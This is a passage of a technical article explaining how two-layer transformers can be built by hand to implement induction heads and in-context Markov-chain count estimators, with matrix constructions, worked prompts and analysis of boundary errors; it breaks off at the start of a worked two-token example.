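# Two-layer transformer constructions for induction and in-context n-gram prediction

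## Induction, in-context counting and the parts of a two-layer transformer

An induction head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, that continues repeated patterns. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how induction heads work in small transformers built from two attention layers. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and each attention layer has one or more heads that perform this operation in parallel.

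Interest in the mechanism grew when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. They had causal evidence for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removed much of this ability. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

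A two-layer transformer is small enough to analyze completely. Several groups have written down the weights by hand and proved what the resulting network computes. They have also extended the construction from copying one token to estimating the statistics of a random process from a single prompt.

### Copying, averaging and longer contexts

The pattern A, B, …, A → B covers three tasks of increasing difficulty.

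In the first, A has one relevant earlier occurrence and the network copies whatever came after it. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that came after the earlier match and makes that token more likely in the output. They use random tokens so that knowledge of language doesn't help. The rule works for any A and B, so the weights cannot simply hold a table of common word pairs.

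In the second task, A has occurred several times with different successors, as in A, B, …, A, C, …, A, and the model must predict the next token. If the text comes from a random process, a sensible prediction gives B and C probabilities in proportion to how often each one followed A. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on this problem in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Each training sequence came from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. An S × S table of transition probabilities describes such a chain, where S is the vocabulary size. They drew a new table for every sequence, sampling each row uniformly from all probability vectors, so a model could do well only by estimating the table from the prompt.

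The relation between S and the sequence length T largely decides which of the two tasks a network faces. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) contrast their setting with earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, who needed a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length and a head that attends to the most recent match. Nichani, Damian and Lee assume a sequence much longer than the vocabulary, so every token recurs many times and the head has to attend to all the earlier matches.

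The third task conditions on more than one token. In an order-k Markov chain, the next token's distribution depends on the last k tokens, so the table has S^k rows, one for each possible context. With S = 10 and k = 3, there are a thousand rows to estimate from one prompt.

### The order-k count estimator

For the second and third tasks the natural answer is to count. Write the prompt as $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The order-k count estimator finds every earlier place where the last k tokens occurred and reports how often each token came next:

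$$\hat p_k(s) = \frac{\#\{\,i : x_i = s \text{ and } (x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1}) = (x_{T-k+1},\dots,x_T)\,\}}{\#\{\,i : (x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1}) = (x_{T-k+1},\dots,x_T)\,\}}$$

Here i runs from k + 1 to T. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) call this the conditional k-gram model in *Transformers on Markov Data*. In classical language modelling, however, an n-gram model predicts from the preceding n − 1 tokens, so conditioning on k tokens gives a (k + 1)-gram model, and k = 1 gives a bigram model.

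In the nine-token prompt B A C B A C A B A, drawn from a three-token vocabulary, the final A has three earlier occurrences, followed by C, C and B. A head that copied from the most recent match would predict B. The order-1 estimator gives C a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. With k = 2, the context is "B A", which occurred twice before, both times followed by C, so C gets probability 1. With k = 3, the context is "A B A", which has not occurred before, so the estimator's denominator is zero and its value is undefined.

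Plain counting can be overconfident. For k = 2, it gives C a probability of 1 after only two observations. If all possible rows of the transition table are equally likely beforehand, as in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, the best possible prediction adds one to each count. For k = 1 this gives C 1/2, B 1/3 and A 1/6, and for k = 2 it lowers the probability of C to 3/5. The correction shrinks as matches accumulate, and most of the constructions aim at the plain count. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the plain count is one limiting case of what the same circuit can compute.

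### Inside an attention layer

A transformer keeps one vector at each position. At the start this vector encodes only the token there, through an embedding matrix E:

$$h_i^{(0)} = E\,e_{x_i}$$

The vector $e_{x_i}$ is one-hot, with S entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the coordinate for token $x_i$. Hand constructions usually keep E as simple as possible, giving each token its own coordinate. Some models also add a vector that encodes the absolute position i.

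An attention head then computes a score for every pair of positions. It multiplies the vector at the receiving position i by a matrix $W_Q$ to form a query, and the vector at the source position j by a matrix $W_K$ to form a key. The score is their dot product plus a term for distance:

$$z_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) + r_{i-j}$$

The numbers $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ are a relative positional encoding, meaning that they depend only on how far back j lies. If only $r_1$ is large and the query and key matrices are zero, the head attends one step back from every position. D'Angelo and colleagues use these numbers, while Rajaraman and colleagues add a distance-dependent vector to the key and Edelman and colleagues add one to the query. All three methods let a head select a position by its distance.

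A model that predicts the next token must not see it in advance. The causal mask takes care of this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position:

$$m_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad m_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for } j > i$$

The softmax function turns the masked scores into attention weights, which are positive (or zero, where the mask applies) and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(z_{il} + m_{il})}$$

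Softmax also makes averaging possible. Suppose that in the nine-token example the three correct source positions each score β, the attention scale, and the other six score zero. At β = 2 the three positions together receive about 79 percent of the attention weight, and at β = 5 about 99 percent. In the limit of infinite β, called hard attention, each receives exactly one third. The count estimator requires equal attention weights over all the matches, so the design problem is to find parameters that score exact matches higher than anything else. Rajaraman and colleagues define a layer as implementing an order-k induction head if a position's attention is at its maximum exactly when the k tokens before it equal the last k tokens of the prompt.

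Because the attention weights always sum to one, a network must attend to something and can't return "undefined" as the formula does for k = 3. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained induction heads with nothing to match attend to a special token at the start of the text, called a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token.

Finally the head moves something. It multiplies each source vector by a matrix $W_V$ to form a value, averages the values with the attention weights, and applies an output matrix $W_O$. The layer adds the result to the vector that was already there:

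$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

When there are several heads, each adds its own term to a running sum called the residual stream. Since layers only add to this sum, a head can write into coordinates that nothing else uses, and a later head can read those values unchanged. Much of the work of building a transformer by hand is assigning these coordinates.

Some authors use a disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it. This keeps the parts from overlapping without any bookkeeping, but each layer with H heads multiplies the vector's length by H + 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that this variant is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer.

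Full transformers also contain feedforward networks, which process each position separately, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. The simplest constructions omit both. A final matrix maps the vector at position T to the prediction. Language models normally pass this output through another softmax, but a head that averages one-hot vectors already produces a probability distribution, which a second softmax would distort. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves a probability vector unchanged.

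### Why the second head needs a shifted copy of the text

With these parts, a head can easily find the earlier occurrences of A. If the query and key matrices both pass the token's identity through, the score is high wherever the source token equals the current one. This does not solve the task, because the answer is the token after each earlier A. In the example, matching on identity picks out the positions in the third row of the table, which all hold A. The head would therefore predict A, which is the only token that has never followed A in this prompt.

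| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | C | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Token equals A | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Previous token | – | B | A | C | B | A | C | A | B |
| Previous token equals A | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |

The last two rows show how to fix this. If every position also stores the token before it, the head can compare the current token with those stored tokens. The matches are then at positions 3, 6 and 8, which hold C, C and B. Averaging these three tokens gives the order-1 estimate.

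The circuit needs a second layer because the first layer has to make the shifted copy. Before that copy is made, the vector at position 3 holds the token C and nothing about the A before it, so a content match in the first layer has no direct way to find "the token after A". In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) found that one-layer models trained on ordinary text stayed near zero on a test of induction, while their two-layer models learned it abruptly. In the two-layer circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the position's vector. A matching head in the second layer then compares the current token with what the first layer wrote.

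### Three ways for one head to feed another

The matching head depends on the previous-token head through one of its three inputs, which are its queries, keys and values. An earlier head can supply any of a second-layer head's inputs, and Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition.

The algebra makes the distinction exact. Let $u_i$ be what the first-layer head added at position i, so that the second layer reads $h_i + u_i$, and write M for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Leaving distance aside, the second-layer score is a sum of four terms:

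$$(h_i + u_i)^\top M (h_j + u_j) = h_i^\top M h_j + u_i^\top M h_j + h_i^\top M u_j + u_i^\top M u_j$$

The first term compares the two original tokens, which is the plain match that failed above. In the second term the earlier head supplies the query (Q-composition), in the third it supplies the key (K-composition), and in the fourth it supplies both. Induction on a single token needs only the third term, where $h_T$ holds the current token, $u_j$ holds the token before position j, and M gives a high score when the two agree.

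V-composition affects the content a head moves but not which position it attends to. For induction, the matching head should take its values from $h_j$, the token at the matched position, because $u_j$ holds the token before it, which is A again. V-composition is useful for other tasks, such as fetching the token from two places back with two previous-token heads in successive layers. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

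Q-composition can produce the same behaviour in a different way. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In the Q-composition version, the first-layer head matches the current A with the earlier A and writes the earlier A's position into the current vector, whereas the previous-token head writes a token's identity. The second-layer head uses the earlier A's position to form its query, attends to the position after it, and copies the token there.

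An attention head can copy a token's position only if the residual stream contains it. Rotary encoding, a common scheme, encodes position only in the queries and keys, so the values contain no position to copy. A collection of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread therefore uses the previous-token version instead. *Induction Heads Illustrated*, a walkthrough on the Alignment Forum, adds that Q-composition heads seem to form less easily in training.

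The account of induction as K-composition holds for left-to-right models with k = 1. Catruna and Radoi studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The position to fill holds only a mask symbol, so first-layer heads must bring in information from neighbouring tokens to form the query. In the induction heads they analysed, the largest contribution to the score came from the fourth term, where the first layer supplies both the query and the key. Order-k prediction with k ≥ 2 poses a similar difficulty. The vector at position T begins with $x_T$ alone, and the network must bring in $x_{T-1}$ and its predecessors before it can compare whole contexts. The standard constructions for longer contexts therefore use the first layer for both the query and the key.

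### What a construction proves

An explicit construction is an existence proof about what the architecture can represent. It gives one fixed setting of the weights and shows that, for every prompt in which the context has occurred before, the network's output either equals the count estimator or converges to it as the attention scale grows. Because the weights don't depend on the prompt, the same network works for every Markov chain of that order.

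The construction does not show whether training arrives at such weights. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its prediction error, starts from random values and could settle on different weights or stall before reaching these. Nichani and colleagues criticize earlier work on in-context learning for building transformers that run various algorithms without showing that gradient descent finds them.

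A construction also doesn't show that its weights are the only ones that work. Some alternatives differ only trivially. Scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so rotating the queries and keys together changes every entry of both matrices but not the output. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, its coordinates have no preferred directions. A trained network could therefore contain the construction exactly, even if its weights look completely different. Other alternatives differ substantively. For example, induction can work through keys or through queries, and the intermediate vectors carry different information in each case.

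The size of a construction is also only an upper bound on what the task requires, as the order-k problem shows. Early two-layer constructions used k heads in the first layer, one for each of the k preceding tokens, and experiments at the time seemed to confirm that the number of heads had to grow with k. Rajaraman and colleagues then found that two-layer transformers trained with a single head per layer learned chains up to order 4. No known construction could explain this, and their own proof needed a third layer. A year later, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gave a two-layer construction for every k with one head in each layer, using feedforward networks and layer normalisation. The paper also proves that gradient descent learns an induction head, but only for first-order chains and in a simplified version of the network.

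## The first-order construction, matrix by matrix

For k = 1, Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers with one head each, and no feedforward networks, can compute the count estimator. The result is Proposition 2.2 in the first version of their paper and Proposition 2.1 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Their residual stream has width 3S, divided into three blocks of S coordinates. The first block holds the current token, the second receives the previous token, and the third receives the prediction:

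$$h_i^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} e_{x_i} \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; h_i^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} e_{x_i} \\ e_{x_{i-1}} \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; h_i^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} e_{x_i} \\ e_{x_{i-1}} \\ \hat p_1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each layer fills one block and leaves the others unchanged. The prediction must go in a separate block because the residual connection keeps the current token in the first block. If the second head also wrote there, the readout would return the estimate plus an extra count for the current token.

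### What each matrix does

The proof in the first version gives every weight matrix the shape S × 3S. This works for the query and key matrices, which can map a vector of length 3S to a shorter one, but not for the value step, because a head's output must have length 3S to be added to the residual stream. Splitting the value step into a reading matrix $W_V$ and a writing matrix $W_O$ makes all the dimensions fit. In the table, commas separate blocks placed side by side and semicolons separate blocks stacked vertically. I is the S × S identity matrix and c is a large constant.

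| Matrix | Shape | Blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 3S × S | [I; 0; 0] | Places the token in the first block |
| $W_Q^{(1)}$ | S × 3S | [0, 0, 0] | Removes all token content from the first-layer query |
| $W_K^{(1)}$ | S × 3S | [cI, 0, 0] | Gives every position a key whose entries sum to c |
| $W_V^{(1)}$ | S × 3S | [I, 0, 0] | Reads the token at the source position |
| $W_O^{(1)}$ | 3S × S | [0; I; 0] | Writes that token into the second block |
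| $W_Q^{(2)}$ | S × 3S | [cI, 0, 0] | Forms the query from the current token |
| $W_K^{(2)}$ | S × 3S | [0, I, 0] | Forms the key from the stored previous token |
| $W_V^{(2)}$ | S × 3S | [I, 0, 0] | Reads the token at the matched position |
| $W_O^{(2)}$ | 3S × S | [0; 0; I] | Writes the weighted average into the third block |
| $P$ | S × 3S | [0, 0, I] | Reads the prediction from the third block |

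In the first layer everything depends on distance. Edelman and colleagues add a vector $v_{i-j}$ to the query, which consists of ones when j is one step back and of zeros at every other distance. They also divide each score by the square root of the width, as most transformers do:

$$z_{ij}^{(1)} = \frac{(W_Q^{(1)} h_i^{(0)} + v_{i-j})^\top W_K^{(1)} h_j^{(0)}}{\sqrt{3S}} = \begin{cases} c/\sqrt{3S} & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

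The entries of a one-hot vector sum to one, so the product with a vector of ones is c for any token at position j. The identity block in the key matrix therefore does not compare tokens here. As c grows, the softmax moves all the attention weight to position i − 1, and the head writes that position's token into the second block.

The conference version by Edelman and colleagues makes all the weight matrices square and adds the position vector to the key. The query then can't be zero, because a zero query would give every position the same score. A query matrix that sums the entries of the first block solves this, because the sum is always one.

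The second layer has no position vector, so its score depends only on content. Write β for $c/\sqrt{3S}$, the attention scale. The product of the query and key matrices, with the division included, has a single nonzero block:

$$M = \frac{(W_Q^{(2)})^\top W_K^{(2)}}{\sqrt{3S}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \beta I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of M belong to the receiving position and the columns to the source. The identity block lies in the row for "current token" and the column for "previous token", so the score is

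$$z_{ij}^{(2)} = (h_i^{(1)})^\top M\, h_j^{(1)} = \beta\, e_{x_i}^\top e_{x_{j-1}} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x_{j-1} = x_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is K-composition with nothing else mixed in. Of the four terms in the general expansion of a second-layer score, the two in which the first layer supplies the query vanish, because the first head writes nothing into the first block. The plain token-to-token term vanishes too, because the embedding leaves the second block empty. Multiplying through the first layer gives the same result in another form:

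$$W_K^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)}\, W_V^{(1)} = [\,I,\; 0,\; 0\,]$$

This product, applied to the original vector at position j − 1, returns that position's token, so the key at position j is the identity of the preceding token. For a general induction head, Elhage and colleagues write the same term as a previous-token attention pattern combined with an S × S matrix W that compares tokens. They test trained heads by checking whether the eigenvalues of such matrices are positive. In the construction, W is βI, so its eigenvalues are all β. The matrix that carries a token from the input to the output is the identity, so its eigenvalues are all 1.

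The same result holds for any W in which each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, not just for the identity. If the current token is a, every match scores $W_{aa}$, and every position preceded by another token b scores $W_{ab}$. As W is scaled up, all the attention therefore goes to the matches in the limit, in equal shares.

Nor do the three pieces of information need separate coordinates. In *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), each token a has an input vector $w_E(a)$, a second vector $w_1(a) = W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} w_E(a)$ that the first head produces when it copies the token, and an output vector $w_U(a)$. The first head uses absolute position vectors to attend one step back. The second matches $w_E(a)$ against $w_1(a)$ and translates the token it attends to into its output vector. If all these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other,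 the score matrix

$$M = \beta \sum_a w_E(a)\, w_1(a)^\top$$

does the same job as the identity block. The block construction is the case in which $w_E(a)$, $w_1(a)$ and $w_U(a)$ are the same one-hot vector placed in the first, second and third block.

### The version with two extra coordinates

Rajaraman and colleagues proved the result again as their Theorem 4.1, with a width of 3S + 2. Their embedding begins with two constants, followed by the same three blocks, and multiplies everything by a large number κ:

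$$h_i^{(0)} = \kappa\,[\,1,\; 1,\; e_{x_i},\; 0,\; 0\,]^\top$$

The proof gives the width as 2S + 2 at one point, but the listed entries add up to 3S + 2. The constant in the first coordinate lets the network handle position without using the token block. The first-layer query and key matrices both keep only that coordinate. The key's position vector subtracts κ from that coordinate at every distance except one, so the key is κ for the previous token and zero for every other token. Edelman and colleagues get the same constant without a separate coordinate, by summing a one-hot block.

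The second constant does no work. The first layer discards it. In the second layer both constants enter the query and the key, where they add the same amount to every score:

$$z_{ij}^{(2)} = \kappa^2 \left( 2 + e_{x_i}^\top e_{x_{j-1}} \right)$$

Adding the same amount to every input of a softmax does not change its output, so the 2 has no effect. A width of 3S + 1 would have been enough for this proof, and 3S is enough with the other design.

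The more useful difference between the constructions is where they place the factor that sharpens attention. Edelman and colleagues put c in one weight matrix per layer, so each head can be sharpened separately and the vectors in the residual stream keep their size. Putting κ in the embedding sharpens both heads at once, but it also scales up the tokens that the heads copy, so the final linear layer has to divide by κ to recover a probability distribution.

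### A worked prompt and the false match at position 1

In the prompt A B A C A B C A, with S = 3 and T = 8, the final token is A. The tokens that followed earlier A's are B, C and B, so the order-1 count estimator assigns probability 2/3 to B and 1/3 to C.

Here is what the network stores and scores when the first layer has hard attention:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
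| First block (current token) | A | B | A | C | A | B | C | A |
| Second block (stored previous token) | A | A | B | A | C | A | B | C |
| Second-layer score from position 8 | β | β | 0 | β | 0 | β | 0 | 0 |

Positions 2, 4 and 6 are the correct matches. Position 1 also matches, though it should not, since nothing comes before it. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself in the first layer, and a softmax over one score always returns a weight of 1, so the head records A as A's predecessor. The second layer therefore matches four positions, which hold A, B, C and B. With hard attention, the output is A 1/4, B 1/2 and C 1/4, even though A never follows A in the prompt.

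Neither proof deals with the first position, which has no predecessor. Edelman and colleagues describe the first layer's output as if every position had one. Rajaraman and colleagues state the first-layer pattern only for positions after the first, and start the second layer's sums at position 2. Their final formula is the correct estimator, but the weights they give also attend to position 1.

The false match occurs because attention weights must sum to one. Edelman and colleagues also use a simplified model to study training. Its first layer multiplies by a fixed matrix with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The row for position 1 is all zeros, so that position stores nothing and the model's counts are exact. In the conference version, the simplified model uses a softmax but divides every row by a total taken from the last row. Position 1 then puts a weight of about $e^{-c}$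 on itself instead of 1, and the false match disappears as c grows. The paper bounds the remaining error in the counts at the order of $S\,T^2/e^{c}$.

Raising the attention scale in the ordinary two-layer network does not help, because the false match scores as highly as the true ones. The table compares the outputs at second-layer scales of 2 and 5, with the first layer kept at hard attention. For S = 3 the divisor $\sqrt{3S}$ equals 3, so these scales correspond to c = 6 and c = 15.

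| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-1 count estimator | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Position 1 included, β = 2 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Position 1 included, β = 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Position 1 suppressed, β = 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Position 1 suppressed, β = 5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The lower rows are easy to check by hand. Without position 1, there are three matches, each with weight proportional to $e^\beta$, and four other positions, each with weight proportional to 1. Three of those four hold A and one holds C. At β = 2 the total is 3 × 7.39 + 4 = 26.2, so A receives 3/26.2, or 0.11, of the attention weight. At β = 5 the total is 449, and A receives less than 0.01.

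The leak at low scale is partly useful because it leaves some probability for the unseen transition from A to A. Adding one to each count would do the same, giving A 1/6, B 1/2 and C 1/3 for this prompt.

### Repairing the boundary

After the first layer, position 1 holds A in both its first and second blocks. The second A in a real "A A" holds the same vector, so second-layer weights that act only on content treat both positions identically. Suppressing the false match with such weights would also suppress real repetitions. Any fix must therefore use information other than content.

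One option is to make the second layer's attention score for position 1 very low. A relative encoding can do this by penalising the distance T − 1, but that works for only one prompt length. A language model predicts at every position, and each position is a different distance from the first token. An absolute marker works for all positions. It adds one coordinate that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which the key matrix turns into a large negative score.

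The more common remedy is a BOS token. This adds one symbol to the vocabulary and one coordinate to each block, so the width of the basic construction becomes 3(S + 1). The first real token now has BOS as its predecessor, which no later token matches. The BOS position still has itself recorded as its predecessor, but this creates a false match only when BOS is the current token, before the text begins. For the worked prompt, hard attention then gives B a probability of exactly 2/3 and C exactly 1/3.

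A BOS token also determines what happens when the current token is new. In the basic construction, every score is then zero, so the softmax weights all positions equally and the network returns each token's frequency in the prompt. For the prompt B C A, this would be 1/3 for each token, including A. Suppose instead that the BOS position has a fixed score between 0 and β and contributes a zero vector. Whenever nothing matches, hard attention then puts all its weight on BOS, and the head adds nothing to the output. The resting position that Elhage and colleagues saw in small trained models also appears in GPT-2 small. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, its clearest induction head attended mostly to the BOS token over the original sequence.

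Another option is to change the mask. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer construction without positional encoding, in which the first layer uses a BOS token to work out absolute positions. It then assumes strict causal attention, where a position can attend only to earlier positions. This prevents a token from recording itself as its own predecessor, and BOS gives the first real token something to attend to. However, the strict mask would be a poor choice for the matching head in the basic construction. When a prompt ends in A A, the final A is an observation of what follows A. The count estimator includes it, but a head that cannot attend to its own position would miss it.

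The fault matters less as the prompt gets longer. It arises only when the last token equals the first one. Let m be the number of genuine matches. With hard attention the output is then

$$\frac{m\,\hat p_1 + e_{x_1}}{m+1}$$

which differs from the estimator by at most 1/(m + 1) for any token. In a chain where every token keeps recurring at a steady rate, m grows in proportion to T, so the error shrinks as O(1/T). With three equally common tokens, a prompt of 300 tokens has about 100 matches, and the false one shifts the estimate by at most 0.01. Chance variation in 100 observations is larger, with a standard deviation of up to 0.05. Rajaraman and colleagues also mention an additive error of O(1/T), but theirs comes from storing numbers with about log T bits.

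The recurrence condition is essential. In the prompt A B A, the only genuine match is B, and the false match takes half the probability. The same happens in a prompt of any length if the first token recurs only once, at the end. A network that must copy from a single earlier occurrence therefore needs one of the repairs, but one that estimates a small Markov chain from a long prompt does not.

### From probabilities to logits

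The readout P returns probabilities, but a standard language model outputs logits, which its final softmax converts to probabilities. The correct answer for the worked prompt is (0, 2/3, 1/3), and applying the softmax to it gives 0.23 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.32 for C.

The distortion is worst for confident predictions. If the estimator gives one token a probability of 1, the second softmax reduces it to e/(e + S − 1), which is 0.58 for a vocabulary of three tokens and 0.23 for ten. The correct logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, which no linear readout can compute exactly.

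Edelman and colleagues address the problem in a footnote. They replace the readout by

$$P = [\, b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,\; 0,\; aI \,]$$

where **1** is a column of S ones, so the first block is an S × S matrix with b in every entry. Multiplying it by the current token's one-hot vector gives b for each possible next token. The readout therefore turns an estimated probability p into ap + b, a straight-line approximation to log p. They report that this can come close to the best achievable loss in practice.

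Only $a$ affects the predictions, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. In the worked prompt, B should be twice as likely as C. Their estimated probabilities differ by 1/3, so the ratio is correct if $e^{a/3} = 2$, or $a ≈ 2.08$. The output is then A 1/7, B 4/7 and C 2/7. The probability missing from B and C goes to A, as it did with soft attention.

The same a has to serve every prompt, though, and different distributions call for different values. With two tokens of probability p and 1 − p, the exact value is

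$$a = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2p-1}$$

This is 2 when p is close to 1/2, about 2.75 at p = 0.9 and about 4.7 at p = 0.99. A single compromise value does well over most of the range, which may explain the small loss Edelman and colleagues report, since they worked mainly with two or three tokens and drew the transition probabilities uniformly. The straight line would fit less well for chains with many near-certain transitions.

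The ReLU readout of Rajaraman and colleagues needs no such approximation, and the network represents the count estimator exactly in the limit of hard attention. This exactness is a drawback in training, where the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the worked prompt continues with A, the exact estimator assigns A a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. A linear readout followed by a softmax never outputs zero. In this example, the ReLU version also gives A a nonzero probability as long as the attention scale is finite, because some weight still falls on positions that hold A.

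### Finding the match first and then moving one step on

The construction so far first shifts the text, then matches. Q-composition reverses this order, which changes the matrices. The residual stream now needs blocks for the current token, the position's own location $p_i$, a copied location (initially empty), and the output.

In the first layer, the query and the key both read the token block, and the head writes the location of the matches into the third block as a vector $q_i$. The second layer then compares this location, moved one step forward, with every position's own location:

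$$z_{ij}^{(2)} = \beta\,(R\,q_i)^\top p_j$$

The matrix $R$ shifts positions forward by one, so that $R\,p_j = p_{j+1}$. The nonzero block of the second-layer score matrix now links "copied location" at the receiving position with "own location" at the source. In K-composition, an identity block linked two tokens instead.

Elhage and colleagues call this method pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of computing with memory addresses. The exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread build it with sine and cosine position codes. One pair of coordinates encodes position j as a point on a circle:

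$$p_j = \begin{bmatrix} \cos \alpha j \\ \sin \alpha j \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} \cos \alpha & -\sin \alpha \\ \sin \alpha & \cos \alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

Moving one token forward is a rotation by the angle α, and several pairs with different angles make the code more precise. The current token always matches itself perfectly, so the exercises add a penalty that keeps the first head from attending to the current position. Without this penalty, which K-composition does not need, part of the pointer would aim at the position after the end of the prompt.

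The pointer method, however, has no false match at position 1. The second head attends to a position only if the first head found a copy of the current token just before it, and nothing comes before position 1. In the worked prompt, the first head finds A at positions 1, 3 and 5, so the second head can attend only to positions 2, 4 and 6.

The way the model encodes positions determines whether the second head then recovers the right proportions. The first head returns one vector, the average of the three locations. With a single sine and cosine pair whose cycle is longer than the prompt, this average points in the same direction as the middle location. After the rotation, it points to position 4, which holds C. A second head with sharp attention would then predict C with near certainty, although B is the more frequent successor.

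Giving each position its own coordinate removes the ambiguity but adds T coordinates to every location block. The averaged pointer then has 1/3 in each of three coordinates, and the second head weights positions 2, 4 and 6 equally. Their scores are β/3 instead of β because averaging divides the pointer among the matches. At β = 5, the output is A 0.19, B 0.51 and C 0.30, compared with 0.01, 0.66 and 0.33 for K-composition with position 1 suppressed. With m matches, the second head needs m times the attention scale to reach the same sharpness, and m grows with the prompt. The pointer method therefore suits copying from one earlier occurrence, while K-composition extends to counting without any change.

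Some trained models seem to use pointers. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. Their own models could not have learned it, because they keep position information out of the residual stream.

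## Longer contexts with one copying head per position

The first-order construction compares one stored token with the current one. Conditioning on the last k tokens takes k comparisons, so every position must store the k tokens before it. The most direct way is to put k copying heads in the first layer, with head ℓ copying the token ℓ places back. D'Angelo and colleagues write out all the weights for this design in the proof of their Proposition 3.1.

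### One head for each lag

The copying heads ignore content. Their query and key matrices are zero, and each head has its own list of positional numbers:

$$r^{(\ell)}_{i-j} = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i-j=\ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As δ grows, head ℓ moves all its attention to position i − ℓ, whatever token is there. Head 1 is the familiar previous-token head. D'Angelo and colleagues' disentangled transformer appends the k outputs to the original vector. In an ordinary residual stream, each head's output matrix would write into its own block of S coordinates. Either way, every position after the first k ends up with a stack of k + 1 tokens:

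$$h_i^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} e_{x_i} \\ e_{x_{i-1}} \\ \vdots \\ e_{x_{i-k}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The second layer has a single matching head. It must compare the last k tokens of the prompt, $x_T, \dots, x_{T-k+1}$, with the k tokens before each candidate position j, which are $x_{j-1}, \dots, x_{j-k}$. The tokens to compare are in different blocks. Number the blocks from 0, so that block 0 holds the current token. The newest token of the prompt's context is in block 0 at position T, but its counterpart is in block 1 at position j. The next pair is in blocks 1 and 2, and so on. The score matrix therefore links each block of the query to the following block of the key:

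$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \beta_1 I & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \beta_2 I & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & \beta_k I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

With this numbering, $\beta_\ell I$ is in row ℓ − 1 and column ℓ. D'Angelo and colleagues number the blocks from 0 but give the entries as row r, column r + 1, which is correct only when counting from 1. The score is

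$$z_{Tj} = (h_T^{(1)})^\top M\, h_j^{(1)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \beta_\ell\, \mathbb{1}\{x_{T-\ell+1} = x_{j-\ell}\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 if they don't. If every $\beta_\ell$ equals β, the score is β times the number of agreeing tokens. A full match then scores kβ and any other position at most (k − 1)β, so a full match leads by at least β however long the context is. If the scales differ, the guaranteed lead is the smallest of them.

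For k = 1, the matrix reduces to the one in the first-order construction. The first identity block uses only K-composition, and the other blocks use the first layer's output for both the query and the key.

The first column is zero because the head will copy the candidate's own token as its answer, so that token must not affect the score. The last row is zero because $x_{T-k}$ is outside the context. Position T still stores that token because every position has to store its k predecessors to serve as a key for later positions.

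### A two-token context worked through

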